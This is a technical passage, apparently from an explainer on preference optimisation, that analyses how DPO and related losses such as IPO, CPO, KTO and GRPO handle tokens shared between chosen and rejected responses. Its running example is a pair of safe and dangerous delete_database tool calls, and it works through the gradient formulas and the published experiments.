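If DPO only pushed `production` down, `staging` would lose a lot of probability and `test` would gain. In the pair, the chosen call adds the same list of probabilities to the gradient with the opposite sign, so the side effect on the other logits cancels. This cancellation requires both calls to have the same preceding text. After the argument, the preceding texts differ and the lists no longer match, so squeezing can return.

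Ren and Sutherland's experiments used ordinary chat replies, in which the chosen and rejected versions usually start to differ early. They trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rephrased versions of the chosen and rejected replies. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. To see where the probability had gone, the researchers summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen reply. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, or passes through the data.

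They proposed fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected responses would start out more likely. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's replies beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. The drawback for dangerous tool calls is that the developer would first be training the model to make them.

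It also failed in a later test. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M on chat replies. Under ordinary DPO, the chosen replies lost 11.9 in log-probability and the rejected ones 26.35. With the extra fine-tuning, the chosen replies still lost 12.2. The researchers' own method multiplies the rejected reply's gain by a factor that shrinks as the reply becomes unlikely, and with it the chosen replies gained 1.2 to 1.3. (Because the factor applies to only one of the two responses, a shared prefix would no longer cancel exactly.)

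Other papers also change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model and proves a condition that any replacement must meet to resist displacement, though meeting it may not be enough. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies length-normalized DPO with an added supervised term that directly rewards the chosen response. The fall in the chosen response's probability largely disappeared, but the model still got worse at some tasks outside the training target. The model could therefore get worse at other tasks even if the probability of `staging` stays healthy.

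### How the shared prefix moves anyway

The prefix's prediction terms cancel, so the loss does not depend on the probability of `delete_database`, but the update can still change that probability. By the general formula, a prefix token's probability stays fixed only if its gradient has an inner product of zero with the margin's gradient, and there is no reason to expect exactly zero in a network that uses the same weights at every position. Yuan and colleagues' theorem that the prefix stays fixed assumes that positions share no weights.

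One part of this movement is easy to calculate. Consider only the output layer's weights and only the contribution from position 21. If $h_i$ is the internal state from which the model predicts the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ gives its probabilities there, a prefix token that is neither `staging` nor `production` changes by

$$\kappa\,\langle h_i, h_{21} \rangle\,[p_i(b) - p_i(a)]$$

This is the same formula as for unlisted tokens, multiplied by the similarity between the two positions. Just before `delete_database`, the model gives almost no probability to either environment name, so the bracket is close to 0 and the update barely affects the function name. The effect is larger where the model might have written one of the two values, and largest where the prefix contains one. Where the prefix contains `production`, the bracket has an extra −1. The similarity is usually positive. Razin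 and colleagues found that more than 99% of such inner products between the states of two responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on one chat dataset.

Yuan and colleagues point out that these small movements can add up over a long prefix. If their sum outweighs the change at the divergence point, both complete calls become more likely or both become less likely. Judging by the formula, twenty tokens of JSON should contribute little through the output layer, while several hundred tokens of reasoning about which environment to delete could contribute a lot.

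The deeper layers also carry the update's effect from one prompt to another, and that effect has to be measured. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, measured it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They took one gradient step on a single prompt and action, then checked the probabilities of other actions in other prompts. The probabilities shifted noticeably, most of all for the same action under a different prompt. Agents' prompts are especially prone to this because each one is often the previous prompt plus one new observation. The gradient step in that experiment reinforced an entire action, whereas in the deletion pair only the difference between the two endings can affect other prompts, so the shift may be a different size.

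Gradients from position 21 also pass back through the computation of the prefix. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained some models without such cross-position gradients to measure how much they matter, in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* On an artificial task that rewards preparing a result in advance, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 in one setting, while training without these gradients reached 1.03, hardly better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, removing them made a small model like GPT-2 only slightly worse, but it mattered more for larger models.

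For the deletion calls, the loss at position 21 can therefore train the model to work out which environment the user meant while it is still writing the function name, which is probably desirable. The prefix's internal states can also change a great deal while the probabilities of its tokens hardly change.

Exact cancellation keeps a shared prefix from being penalized for a mistake that comes after it. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), Deng, Li and colleagues trained search agents with GRPO, which rewards or penalizes whole attempts. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong attempts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt. GRPO penalized those good searches along with the wrong answers, so the first search became steadily less likely, until the model produced random tokens. Adding a penalty that applied only to falling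 probabilities stabilized training and raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.350 to 0.480. In a DPO pair, the upward and downward pushes on the first search would cancel exactly if its wording were identical in both attempts, but not if different wording retrieved the same documents.

### Whether to call the tool at all

Both calls name `delete_database` before they differ, so the pair doesn't directly train the model when to ask first. If a user writes "delete the old database" without saying which one, the model should ask. Training on a pair that prefers `staging` makes the model's guess safer, but leaves it about as likely to guess instead of asking.

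Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built preference pairs for this decision in *When2Call*. The chosen response could be a tool call, a follow-up question or an admission that the available tools can't answer, and the rejected response was of a different kind. To get prompts where the model should ask a question, they removed the information for one required argument from the user's request. To keep the model from losing its ability to call tools, they added an equal number of pairs of tool calls in which the rejected call had wrong values or missing parts.

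They trained with a relative of DPO called reward-aware preference optimization. Their 8-billion-parameter model got better at choosing the right behavior, with its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the categories) rising from 31.9 to 52.4. The rate at which it called a tool when it had none fell from 19% to 1.2%, and its accuracy on ordinary calls stayed at about 62%. The two kinds of pair served different purposes in that design, and argument pairs alone would have served only one.

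Reinforcement learning also seems to need a separate signal for this decision. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the reward for deciding correctly whether to call a tool lowered accuracy on the same benchmark from 80.83% to 72.46%. Removing the reward for a correct final answer lowered it only to 78.97%.

Many models write out their reasoning before the call, and a developer who edits only the argument leaves the same reasoning in both responses. If that reasoning ends with "The old database is in production, so I'll delete that one," the mistake is in the shared prefix, where DPO doesn't directly discourage it. Training on the pair instead teaches the model to write `staging` after deciding on production, so that the argument contradicts the reasoning.

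After such a sentence the model might put 0.98 on `production` and 0.01 on `staging`. By the three-way formula, the first step then changes their log-probabilities by −0.03 and +1.97 in units of $\kappa$, and raises that of every unlisted value by 0.97. This is awkward because the most likely unlisted values in that context are other names for production. In the simplified model, the combined probability of all unlisted values would grow almost fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.048, before it began to fall.

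Because the weights are shared, the update may also make the word "production" less likely in the reasoning, including in sentences the developer would want to keep, such as "I must not touch production". A better pair diverges earlier, at the point in the reasoning where the environment is chosen, so that DPO acts directly on the decision that led to the dangerous argument.

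## What happens to the identical tokens after the argument?

The gradients from the eight tokens after the argument don't cancel, because those tokens follow "staging" in one call and "production" in the other. DPO raises their probability in the chosen call and lowers it in the rejected call. Fodeh and colleagues report the same effect in JSON records, where gradients from identical punctuation and field names after the first difference can also fail to cancel.

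The two contexts differ by only one word, though, so the two pushes act on much the same weights. Lowering the probability of `true` after "production" also tends to lower it after "staging". This side effect can outweigh the direct upward push and make the safe call's ending less likely.

### What is left after the subtraction

Take one position in the suffix. Let $u$ be the token that both calls have there, $p^+$ the model's list of next-token probabilities in the chosen call and $p^-$ the list in the rejected call. At the divergence point, the calls had different tokens but the same list of probabilities, so the list dropped out and the tokens remained. In the suffix, the token drops out and the lists remain:

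$$(e_u - p^+) - (e_u - p^-) = p^- - p^+$$

If both calls used a single set of logits at this position, the update wouldn't depend on $u$. It would raise the logits of tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability after "production" than after "staging", and lower the logits of tokens for which the reverse is true. The model would therefore learn to continue the safe call more like it currently continues the dangerous one.

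In a real network the two predictions share weights but start from different internal states, so the overlap is only partial. Suppose that training changes only the output layer, which turns the internal state into logits. Let the two states have the same length $\|h\|$, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Counting only this position's terms from the two calls, the logits in the chosen call change by

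$$\kappa \|h\|^2 \left[(1-c)\,e_u + c\,p^- - p^+\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is again the learning rate times $\beta$ times the pair weight. With $c = 0$ the bracket is $e_u - p^+$, an ordinary upward push on $u$ that the rejected call doesn't affect. With $c = 1$ it is $p^- - p^+$, as above.

The condition for a fall is simplest when only two next tokens are possible, such as `true` and `false`. Let $q^+$ be the probability of the shared token in the chosen call and $q^-$ its probability in the rejected call. To first order,

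$$\Delta \log q^+ \approx 2\kappa \|h\|^2 (1-q^+)\left[(1-q^+) - c\,(1-q^-)\right]$$

The shared token loses probability in the chosen call when

$$c > \frac{1-q^+}{1-q^-}$$

Suppose the model gives `true` a probability of 0.99 after "staging" and 0.90 after "production". The threshold is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The internal states at the same point in two nearly identical calls probably have a cosine similarity well above 0.1, so `true` should become less likely in the safe call. If the probabilities are reversed, the threshold is 10, which no cosine can exceed, so `true` becomes more likely in the safe call.

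The exact threshold depends on the simplifications. If the remaining probability goes to `false` after "staging" but to some third token after "production", the threshold doubles to 0.2. If the rejected call's internal state is longer than the chosen call's, the threshold falls in proportion.

### Which suffix tokens move

This table applies the formula to several tokens with a cosine of 0.9. The changes in log-probability are in units of $\kappa\|h\|^2$, so they can be compared with the changes at the argument in the previous section.

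| Suffix token | Probability after `staging` | Probability after `production` | Threshold | Change in the chosen call | Change in the rejected call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation mark | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.5 | −0.000002 | −0.000004 |
| `true` for `confirm` | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | −0.0016 | −0.018 |
| `true` for `confirm`, reversed | 0.90 | 0.99 | 10 | +0.018 | +0.0016 |
| `true` for `skip_backup` | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.31 | −1.13 |

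The probability of the closing quotation mark hardly falls, although its cosine is above the threshold, because the formula multiplies two numbers that are both close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the token. The same is true of colons, braces and the end-of-turn token. Field names are less predictable than they look, because a model that has just written "staging" may close the record instead of adding an optional `confirm` field.

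Near-certain tokens therefore matter less than their number suggests. Fodeh and colleagues argue that DPO wastes much of its update on the fixed parts of a record. Part of their evidence is that the tokens carrying the scored decisions make up only about 20% of the output in one of their datasets and 13% in the other. Token counts alone can't establish the claim, because a hundred near-certain braces can have a smaller combined gradient than one uncertain value. But Fodeh and colleagues also measured where the gradient went, and a visible share went to punctuation and field names under DPO and several of its variants.

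For `confirm`, the changes are small but they accumulate. The same simplified model assumes internal states of equal length throughout and no effects between positions. In that model, by the time `staging` and `production` have contributed 10 to the margin, the probability of `true` has fallen from 0.99 to about 0.96 in the safe call and from 0.90 to roughly 0.6 in the dangerous one. Many developers would accept the drop in the safe call, because a model that has wrongly written "production" is now less likely to confirm the deletion.

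The log-probability of a second argument can change much more if that argument depends on the first. Suppose the tool also has a `skip_backup` argument, which both calls set to `true`. Skipping the backup is reasonable for a test database but reckless for a production one, so the model might give `true` a probability of 0.7 after "staging" and 0.1 after "production". The first update then lowers the log-probability of `true` in the safe call by 0.31. If the model already wrote `staging` 90% of the time and almost never wrote `production`, the log-probability of `staging` rises by only 0.10, so the safe call as a whole becomes less likely.

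Setting `skip_backup` to `false` in both calls wouldn't reverse this. The model would start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 for `false`, and the update would raise both. The update makes `false` more likely relative to `true` whichever value the developer writes, because it depends mostly on the difference between the two lists of probabilities, not on the shared token.

The second argument, `skip_backup`, also adds to the margin. In the first step of this example it adds 0.83 units and the environment adds 2, so `skip_backup` accounts for 29% of the total. Its share comes from making `true` less likely after "production", which does nothing to stop the model from choosing production. It still shrinks the pair weight, which slows later learning about the environment. A developer who logs the margin should record the share from `skip_backup` separately.

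Putting the risky argument last avoids most of this. If `confirm` and `skip_backup` come before `environment`, they are in the shared prefix and their terms cancel, leaving only closing punctuation in the suffix. But the model would then have to generate the value of `skip_backup` before it had named the environment.

### Yuan and colleagues' theorem

The calculations so far cover one suffix position at a time. Yuan and colleagues prove a result for whole responses, their Theorem 3, about two responses of equal length that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle. After one DPO step, to first order, the chosen response's tokens change as follows:

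- Before the differing token, their log-probabilities stay the same.
- At the differing token, the log-probability rises.
- After it, the log-probabilities fall, so a longer suffix means a larger total fall.

The proof treats the logits at each position as adjustable and subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen response's gradient position by position. This is the output-layer formula with the cosine set to 1. If every context had its own logits, the cosine would be 0, the rejected call couldn't affect the chosen call's suffix, and every token in that suffix would become more likely. The theorem therefore assumes that the two contexts overlap completely, but in a real network the overlap has to be measured.

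It also assumes that, at every suffix position, the model gives the shared token at least as much probability in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and gives every other token at most as much. Yuan and colleagues credit this assumption to Pal and colleagues, who had observed that DPO lowers the chosen response's probability when the two responses are only a few edits apart.

For `confirm`, probabilities of 0.99 against 0.90 satisfy the assumption. Reversing them violates it and turns the fall into a rise. A developer can check a real pair by running the starting model once on each call and comparing the probabilities of the suffix tokens.

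How the pair was made suggests whether the assumption holds. Suppose the model wrote the safe call, sampling the suffix after `staging`, and a developer then replaced `staging` with `production`. Text sampled in one context has, on average, at least as high a log-probability there as in another, because the average gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The assumption should therefore hold for the suffix as a whole, averaged over many such pairs, though individual tokens can be exceptions. If instead the model wrote the dangerous call and a developer corrected it, the suffix should be more likely after `production`, and the theorem's prediction would tend to reverse.

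Even when the assumption holds, the theorem gives only the direction of each change, not its size. With a cosine of 1, `true` loses 0.0018 per step if its probability is 0.99 in one call and 0.90 in the other. If the model initially assigns 0.3 to `staging` and 0.6 to `production`, the argument gains 1.3, and more than 700 such suffix tokens would be needed to cancel that gain. If the model initially assigns 0.9 to `staging`, the gain is about 0.10, and 57 tokens would be enough. The deletion call's eight tokens are too few in either case, unless the model is as uncertain about one of them as it is about `skip_backup`.

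Effects between different positions could change these totals. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for longer responses that pairs every position in one response with every position in the other, and the chosen response's positions with each other. For each pair, the formula multiplies the inner product of the two internal states by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Their CHES score replaces all these coefficients with 1. This is a poor approximation for JSON, where near-certain tokens have coefficients close to zero. In the output-layer calculation, the coefficient that links the two occurrences of `true` is 0.002.

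### The GPT-2 experiment

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues tested the theorem on GPT-2 small with the sentiment task described earlier, using messages such as "1 week to my Birthday!" They fine-tuned the model first, then ran DPO with four response formats.

| Format | Chosen response to a positive message | Chosen response's log-probability during DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive." | Rose |
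| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment." | Fell |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Did not rise |

The pattern fits the theorem. The chosen response became more likely only when nothing followed the differing word, and its likelihood fell more when the suffix was longer.

With single-token answers, the cosine between the chosen and rejected responses' gradients quickly became negative and stayed there. With a suffix it was positive, and it was higher for the long suffix than for the short one. The researchers also compared gradients token by token in one example from the prefix-and-suffix format. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine, while those for identical tokens had much higher cosines, some close to 1. In the two-token, output-layer calculation,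 the cosine between the gradients equals the cosine between the internal states, so the high values for identical tokens suggest that real suffixes are often above the threshold, at least in this small model.

However, the experiment confirms the pattern better than it confirms the explanation. Under the researchers' condition, the chosen response should become less likely only if the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. They acknowledge that the inner product did not exceed this threshold with either the short or the long suffix. Their first-order theory therefore predicted that the chosen response would become more likely in two cases where it became less likely. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

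Other pairs in the dataset may also have contributed. "Positive sentiment" is the chosen response to a cheerful message and the rejected response to a gloomy one, and Razin and colleagues show that a response's probability falls further when it is also the rejected response to other prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the single-token answers were also chosen for some prompts and rejected for others, and their probability still rose.

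A dataset of deletion calls could have the same overlap. If some users want to delete a staging database and others want to delete a retired production database, `"confirm": true` follows both "staging" and "production" in chosen calls and in rejected ones. Training would then raise the probability of `true` after "staging" in some pairs and lower it in others, so these effects would partly cancel across the dataset, even though they don't cancel within a pair.

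### Evidence from larger models

Yuan and colleagues also trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the chosen and rejected log-probabilities again tended to move together. But those runs used ordinary summaries and chat replies, where the responses differ in many places, so they don't isolate the effect of a suffix. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance doesn't predict displacement, but that result has the same limitation because it also comes from ordinary chat replies.

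*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence about the theorem's assumption. The study used a stronger model to correct wrong answers to grade-school math problems by the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, changing as little as possible. It then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer each correction to its own failed attempt. Even the smallest edits removed 116 tokens and added 160 on average, so these pairs are much less alike than the two deletion calls.

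During training, the corrections were less likely under the model than the attempts they came from, with a median log-probability gap of 86 for the smallest edits. Across the three edit sizes tested, the edited tokens accounted for 94 to 95% of the gap. The tokens before the first edit canceled, and the remaining 5 to 6% came from identical tokens after an edit.

This remainder, 4 or 5 units of log-probability for the smallest edits, has the opposite sign from the one Theorem 3 assumes. Together, the shared tokens were less likely in the chosen response than in the rejected one, as the sampling argument predicts, since the model had written the rejected answers itself. By the output-layer formula, such tokens would tend to gain probability in the chosen response. Deshmukh and colleagues didn't measure that gain. Their figures compare two responses at the same moment and don't show how a token's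 probability changes during training.

A developer can also protect the safe call's suffix by changing the loss. In *Focused-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used models of about 7 billion parameters to study pairs of programs that share a beginning and an end but differ in the middle. They observed that the ending is often the same or similar whether or not the middle contains an error. Their loss keeps the shared ending's term for the correct program, drops it for the incorrect one, and doubles the weight of the differing middle.

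Without the rejected term, the bracket in the output-layer formula becomes $e_u - p^+$, so the shared token's own term pushes up its probability in the chosen call, no matter how likely the token is after the wrong middle. In the deletion calls, this loss would protect `true` after "staging". It would also remove the direct push against `true` after "production", which had the useful side effect of making the model less likely to confirm a dangerous deletion.

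### Arguments of several tokens

Real arguments are often longer than one token. After the first token that differs, the rest of the argument follows different text in each call, so only that first token gives a direct comparison between safe and dangerous.

Later tokens within the argument may also be identical, and these behave like part of the shared suffix. Suppose the argument is a server name, `test-eu` in the chosen call and `prod-eu` in the rejected call, and the tokenizer splits each name before the hyphen. If `-eu` has probability 0.8 after `test` and 0.6 after `prod`, and `-us` is the only alternative, the cosine threshold is 0.5. With a cosine of 0.9, the first update lowers the log-probability of `-eu` by 0.06 in the chosen call and by 0.18 in the rejected call. The model becomes more likely to choose an American server even though both calls name a European one. If the user's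 request makes the region clear, `-eu` is nearly certain in both calls and the effect disappears.

The two arguments can also differ in more than one token. Suppose the chosen call names database `4417`, the rejected call names `9052`, and the tokenizer splits each number into pairs of digits. DPO compares `44` with `90` directly. It also raises `17` after `44` and lowers `52` after `90`, but these are separate predictions, so probability taken from `52` doesn't go directly to `17`. If both numbers appear in the prompt, the model can copy them, so the second pair of digits is nearly certain after the first. Almost all the learning then happens at the first pair.

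When the later tokens are less certain, lowering the probability of the rejected call's later tokens can have side effects. At the divergence point, the chosen call offset the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described, in which pushing down an unlikely token moves probability to the most likely one. After `90`, no chosen token follows the same text, so nothing offsets the effect exactly. If `17` is more likely than `52` after `90`, lowering `52` makes `17` even more likely there, and `9017` might be another production database. This matters only when the model has already written `90`, which DPO makes less likely by lowering `90` relative to `44`.

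These effects can be largest in long free-text arguments, such as database queries or shell commands, where dozens of shared tokens might follow one dangerous word. In `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE created < '2025-01-01'`, for example, the rejected call might differ only in replacing `sessions` with `customers`. A model could assign the date filter a fairly high probability after `sessions` and a much lower one after `customers`, where it might predict a filter on a customer number instead. DPO would then tend to lower the probability of the date filter in both queries. The safe query could lose part of the condition that limits what it deletes, even though both training examples included that condition.

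## Which other losses keep the cancellation?

The shared prefix cancels in any loss that gives the two calls equal and opposite weights at every prefix token. Several alternatives to DPO do this, and others break the balance, some of them on purpose. To compare them, write one step of gradient descent on a pair as a move in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_t d_t^+ \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid x, y_{<t}^+) \;-\; \sum_t d_t^- \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^- \mid x, y_{<t}^-)$$

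where $d_t^+$ is the chosen call's weight at position $t$ and $d_t^-$ is the rejected call's. At a prefix position both terms contain the gradient of the same log-probability, so what remains is

$$(d_t^+ - d_t^-)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(p_t \mid x, p_{<t})$$

The difference in parentheses is the leftover weight. If it is positive, the loss directly pushes the prefix token's probability up, as ordinary fine-tuning on that token would, and if it is negative, the loss pushes it down. In DPO both weights are $\beta\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$, so the leftover is zero.

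Yuan and colleagues put ten preference losses into one form, from which the weights are easy to read:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\, m\big(h^+(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)) - h^-(\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x))\big) + \Lambda(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)) \,\right]$$

The chosen weight is $m'$ times the slope of $h^+$, plus the slope of $\Lambda$. The rejected weight is $m'$ times the slope of $h^-$. The outer function $m$ multiplies both sides equally, so changing it can't break the cancellation. A prefix survives only if $h^+$ and $h^-$ have different slopes or if $\Lambda$ is present. (The table in their paper prints IPO and KTO with signs that don't fit this formula, so the versions below follow other papers.)

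### Changing the outer function

IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared distance from a target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(M_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

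Both weights are $2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - M_\theta\right)$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. At a margin of 3, both weights are 4. At a margin of 7, both are −4, so training lowers the probability of `staging` and raises that of `production` until the margin returns to 5. The prefix cancels in both cases.

IPO as originally published keeps the cancellation. Yuan and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's TRL library instead averages each response's log-probability over its tokens, a change that IPO's inventors later said improved performance. With averaging, the prefix cancels only if the two calls have the same number of tokens.

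R-DPO, a variant meant to counter a bias toward long responses, includes a multiple of the length difference inside the sigmoid. This term is constant for any one pair. It changes the pair weight, but both calls still share that weight, so the prefix cancels even when the lengths differ.

The cancellation does not need a reference model either. The preference part of CPO is $-\log\sigma(\beta[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)])$, in which the prefix drops out just as it does in DPO. DPO starts every pair at a weight of 0.5, but CPO has no reference model, so it starts with less weight on pairs that the model already gets right. For example, if a model gives `staging` a probability of 0.9 and `production` 0.001, and the suffix is equally likely in both calls, CPO with $\beta = 0.1$ starts the pair at a weight of 0.34.

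### Adding a likelihood term for the chosen call

CPO has a second term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, which directly rewards the chosen response. It adds $\lambda$ to the chosen weight and nothing to the rejected one, so every prefix token is left with a weight of $\lambda$.

The leftover gradient on the prefix can be large compared with the preference part. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair weight of 0.5, each call's weight in the preference part is 0.05. If $\lambda$ is 1, the leftover's weight is 20 times that. The leftover also doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so late in training the pair acts mostly as a demonstration of the chosen call.

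SLiC-HF combines a similar likelihood term with a hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set amount $\delta$. Beyond that point the hinge loss contributes no gradient, and the leftover is still $\lambda$. This assumes, as Yuan and colleagues do, that the likelihood term applies to the chosen response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, instead write it for responses sampled from a model. In that version the gradient on the pair's shared prefix cancels, and only sampled responses that happen to begin the same way directly affect the prefix.

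DPO-Positive adds its extra term only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. In Yuan and colleagues' notation, the leftover is $\lambda$ times the pair weight when the term is on and zero when it is off. Whether the term is on depends on the whole call, including the prefix. In the earlier numerical example, the prefix had gained 0.3, `staging` had gained 0.8 and the suffix had lost 0.05, for a total of 1.05, so the term would be off. If the prefix had lost 5 instead, the total would be −4.25 and the term would push every token of the safe call back up. DPO would treat the two cases identically. A prefix gain of 1 can also outweigh a loss of 0.9 at `staging`, which keeps the term off when the developer would want it on.

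The extra push helps when the model is unsure of a token that both calls share. Suppose a tool's `env` argument was recently renamed `environment`, and the model still writes the old name 40% of the time. Both calls in the pair use the new name, so DPO has no direct gradient there and the model may keep producing calls that fail. A likelihood term corrects this, and its effect is automatically larger on uncertain tokens. In the free-logit model with two possible tokens, a step raises the log-probability of a token with probability $q$ by $2(1-q)^2$ in units of the learning rate times $\lambda$. That is 0.32 for the field name at 0.6 and 0.0002 for a brace at 0.99. Fodeh and colleagues select uncertain tokens explicitly, applying their term only to tokens in the chosen call that fall below a confidence threshold.

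It also protects the tokens after the argument. In the output-layer model, a shared suffix token loses probability in the safe call when the cosine between the two internal states exceeds a threshold. Unequal weights multiply that threshold by $d^+/d^-$. Weights of 1.05 and 0.05 raise the threshold for `true` after `confirm` from 0.1 to 2.1, which is above the maximum cosine of 1. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on a summarization dataset, the chosen responses consistently became more likely under CPO, SLiC-HF and DPO-Positive, while both responses tended to become less likely under DPO and R-DPO. These results are consistent with the direction of the effect, but the summaries weren't near-identical, so they don't specifically test what happens to prefixes.

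In tool calls, the shared prefix also includes `delete_database`, so a pair meant to teach the choice of environment now also trains the model to make a deletion call in response to this prompt. That does little harm if the user clearly asked for a deletion. If the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked a question first, the likelihood term reinforces the wrong behavior, whereas plain DPO would have had little effect on it.

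### KTO: separate weights for good and bad calls

KTO doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it for data in which someone has labeled each response as desirable or undesirable, and they apply it to preference data by splitting each pair into two examples. Let $g$ be a call's gain in log-probability over the reference model. The loss, apart from constants, is

$$-\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(g^+ - z_0)) \quad \text{for a desirable call}, \qquad -\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - g^-)) \quad \text{for an undesirable one}$$

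The coefficients $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind counts. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. KTO doesn't backpropagate through $z_0$, so it affects only the weights. Writing $s(u) = \sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, the leftover weight on a shared prefix is

$$\beta\left[\lambda_D\, s(\beta(g^+ - z_0)) - \lambda_U\, s(\beta(g^- - z_0))\right]$$

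The function $s$ peaks at 0.25 when its argument is 0 and falls off equally on both sides. Before the first update, both gains and $z_0$ are 0, so with equal coefficients the prefix gradients cancel exactly.

After that, the cancellation generally doesn't hold, because the call whose gain is further from $z_0$ has the smaller weight. As long as the safe call has gained more than the dangerous one, an update with equal coefficients raises the prefix's probability when the average of the two gains is below $z_0$ and lowers it when the average is above. Since the prefix's own gain is part of both calls' gains, this tends to counteract drift in the prefix, but only weakly. If the prefix in the earlier example had lost 5, the gains would be −4.25 and −6.08. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0$ and both coefficients at 1, the leftover would be about $0.011\beta$, or 4% of the weight each call started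 with.

Unequal coefficients matter much more. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which makes a shared prefix more likely. They add that giving undesirable examples more weight may work better when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in toxicity prevention. A developer training on dangerous tool calls might well follow that advice. With $\lambda_D = 0.5$ and $\lambda_U = 1$, the first update leaves $-0.125\beta$ uncancelled on every prefix token. The model would learn to avoid `production`, but it would also become less likely to write `delete_database`, or even the brace that opens a tool call.

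Ethayarajh and colleagues found that cutting $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 0.5 on general chat data lowered a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5. Raising it to 2 also lowered the score, to 45.3. Chat replies share little opening text, so a shared prefix probably doesn't explain these drops.

If the software also shuffles the examples after splitting the pairs, the safe call and the dangerous call can land in different updates. The first update then changes the model before the software computes the second gradient, so the two gradients on the prefix no longer cancel exactly, even with equal weights.

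### Reweighting the tokens of one call

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) weights rejected tokens individually because a rejected response is rarely entirely wrong. It keeps every chosen token's weight at 1 and multiplies each rejected token's term by a weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1. $w_t$ is lower when the token's gradient points in the same direction as the gradients of chosen responses, because penalizing that token would interfere with what the model should learn.

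On a shared prefix, DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel, so weakening only the downward one leaves a net upward push. The weight of this net push is $(1 - w_t)$ times DPO's weight, which is never negative.

The size of the leftover depends on how Dutulescu and colleagues compute the weights. They divide each token's alignment score by the largest absolute score in the response and put the negative of the result through a sigmoid, so every $w_t$ lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A token that the model is nearly certain of has a tiny gradient, so its score is near 0 and its weight is near 0.5. Most of the JSON before the argument should therefore have a leftover of about half DPO's weight. The effect resembles a small likelihood term, except that it fades as the loss falls.

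The prefix also no longer cancels in the quantity that replaces the margin. With $w_t = 0.5$, a gain of 2 on the prefix adds 1 to that quantity. The model can therefore reduce the loss a little by becoming more confident about `delete_database`, without learning anything about environments.

Weighting the tokens of both calls preserves the cancellation only if the two copies of each prefix token get the same weight. TIS-DPO, for example, derives token weights from the probability gap between two contrasting models. When Dutulescu and colleagues tested it, they normalized those weights within each response, so a prefix token's final weight depends partly on the tokens after the divergence point, which differ between the two calls. AAO gives a token less weight when the other response contains a close match. Both copies of a prefix token have an exact match, so their weights should be equal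 and their gradients should cancel.

### Groups of sampled calls

In reinforcement learning the calls come from the model itself. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then pushes every token of a response up or down in proportion to that response's advantage $a_i$. If every call in the group begins with the same prefix, the leftover weight on it is

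$$\sum_i c_i\, a_i$$

where $c_i$ is whatever factor the loss applies to response $i$. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that the advantages in a group sum to zero. The prefix therefore cancels if $c_i$ is the same for every response. With two calls, one rewarded and one not, the advantages are equal and opposite, like the weights in DPO.

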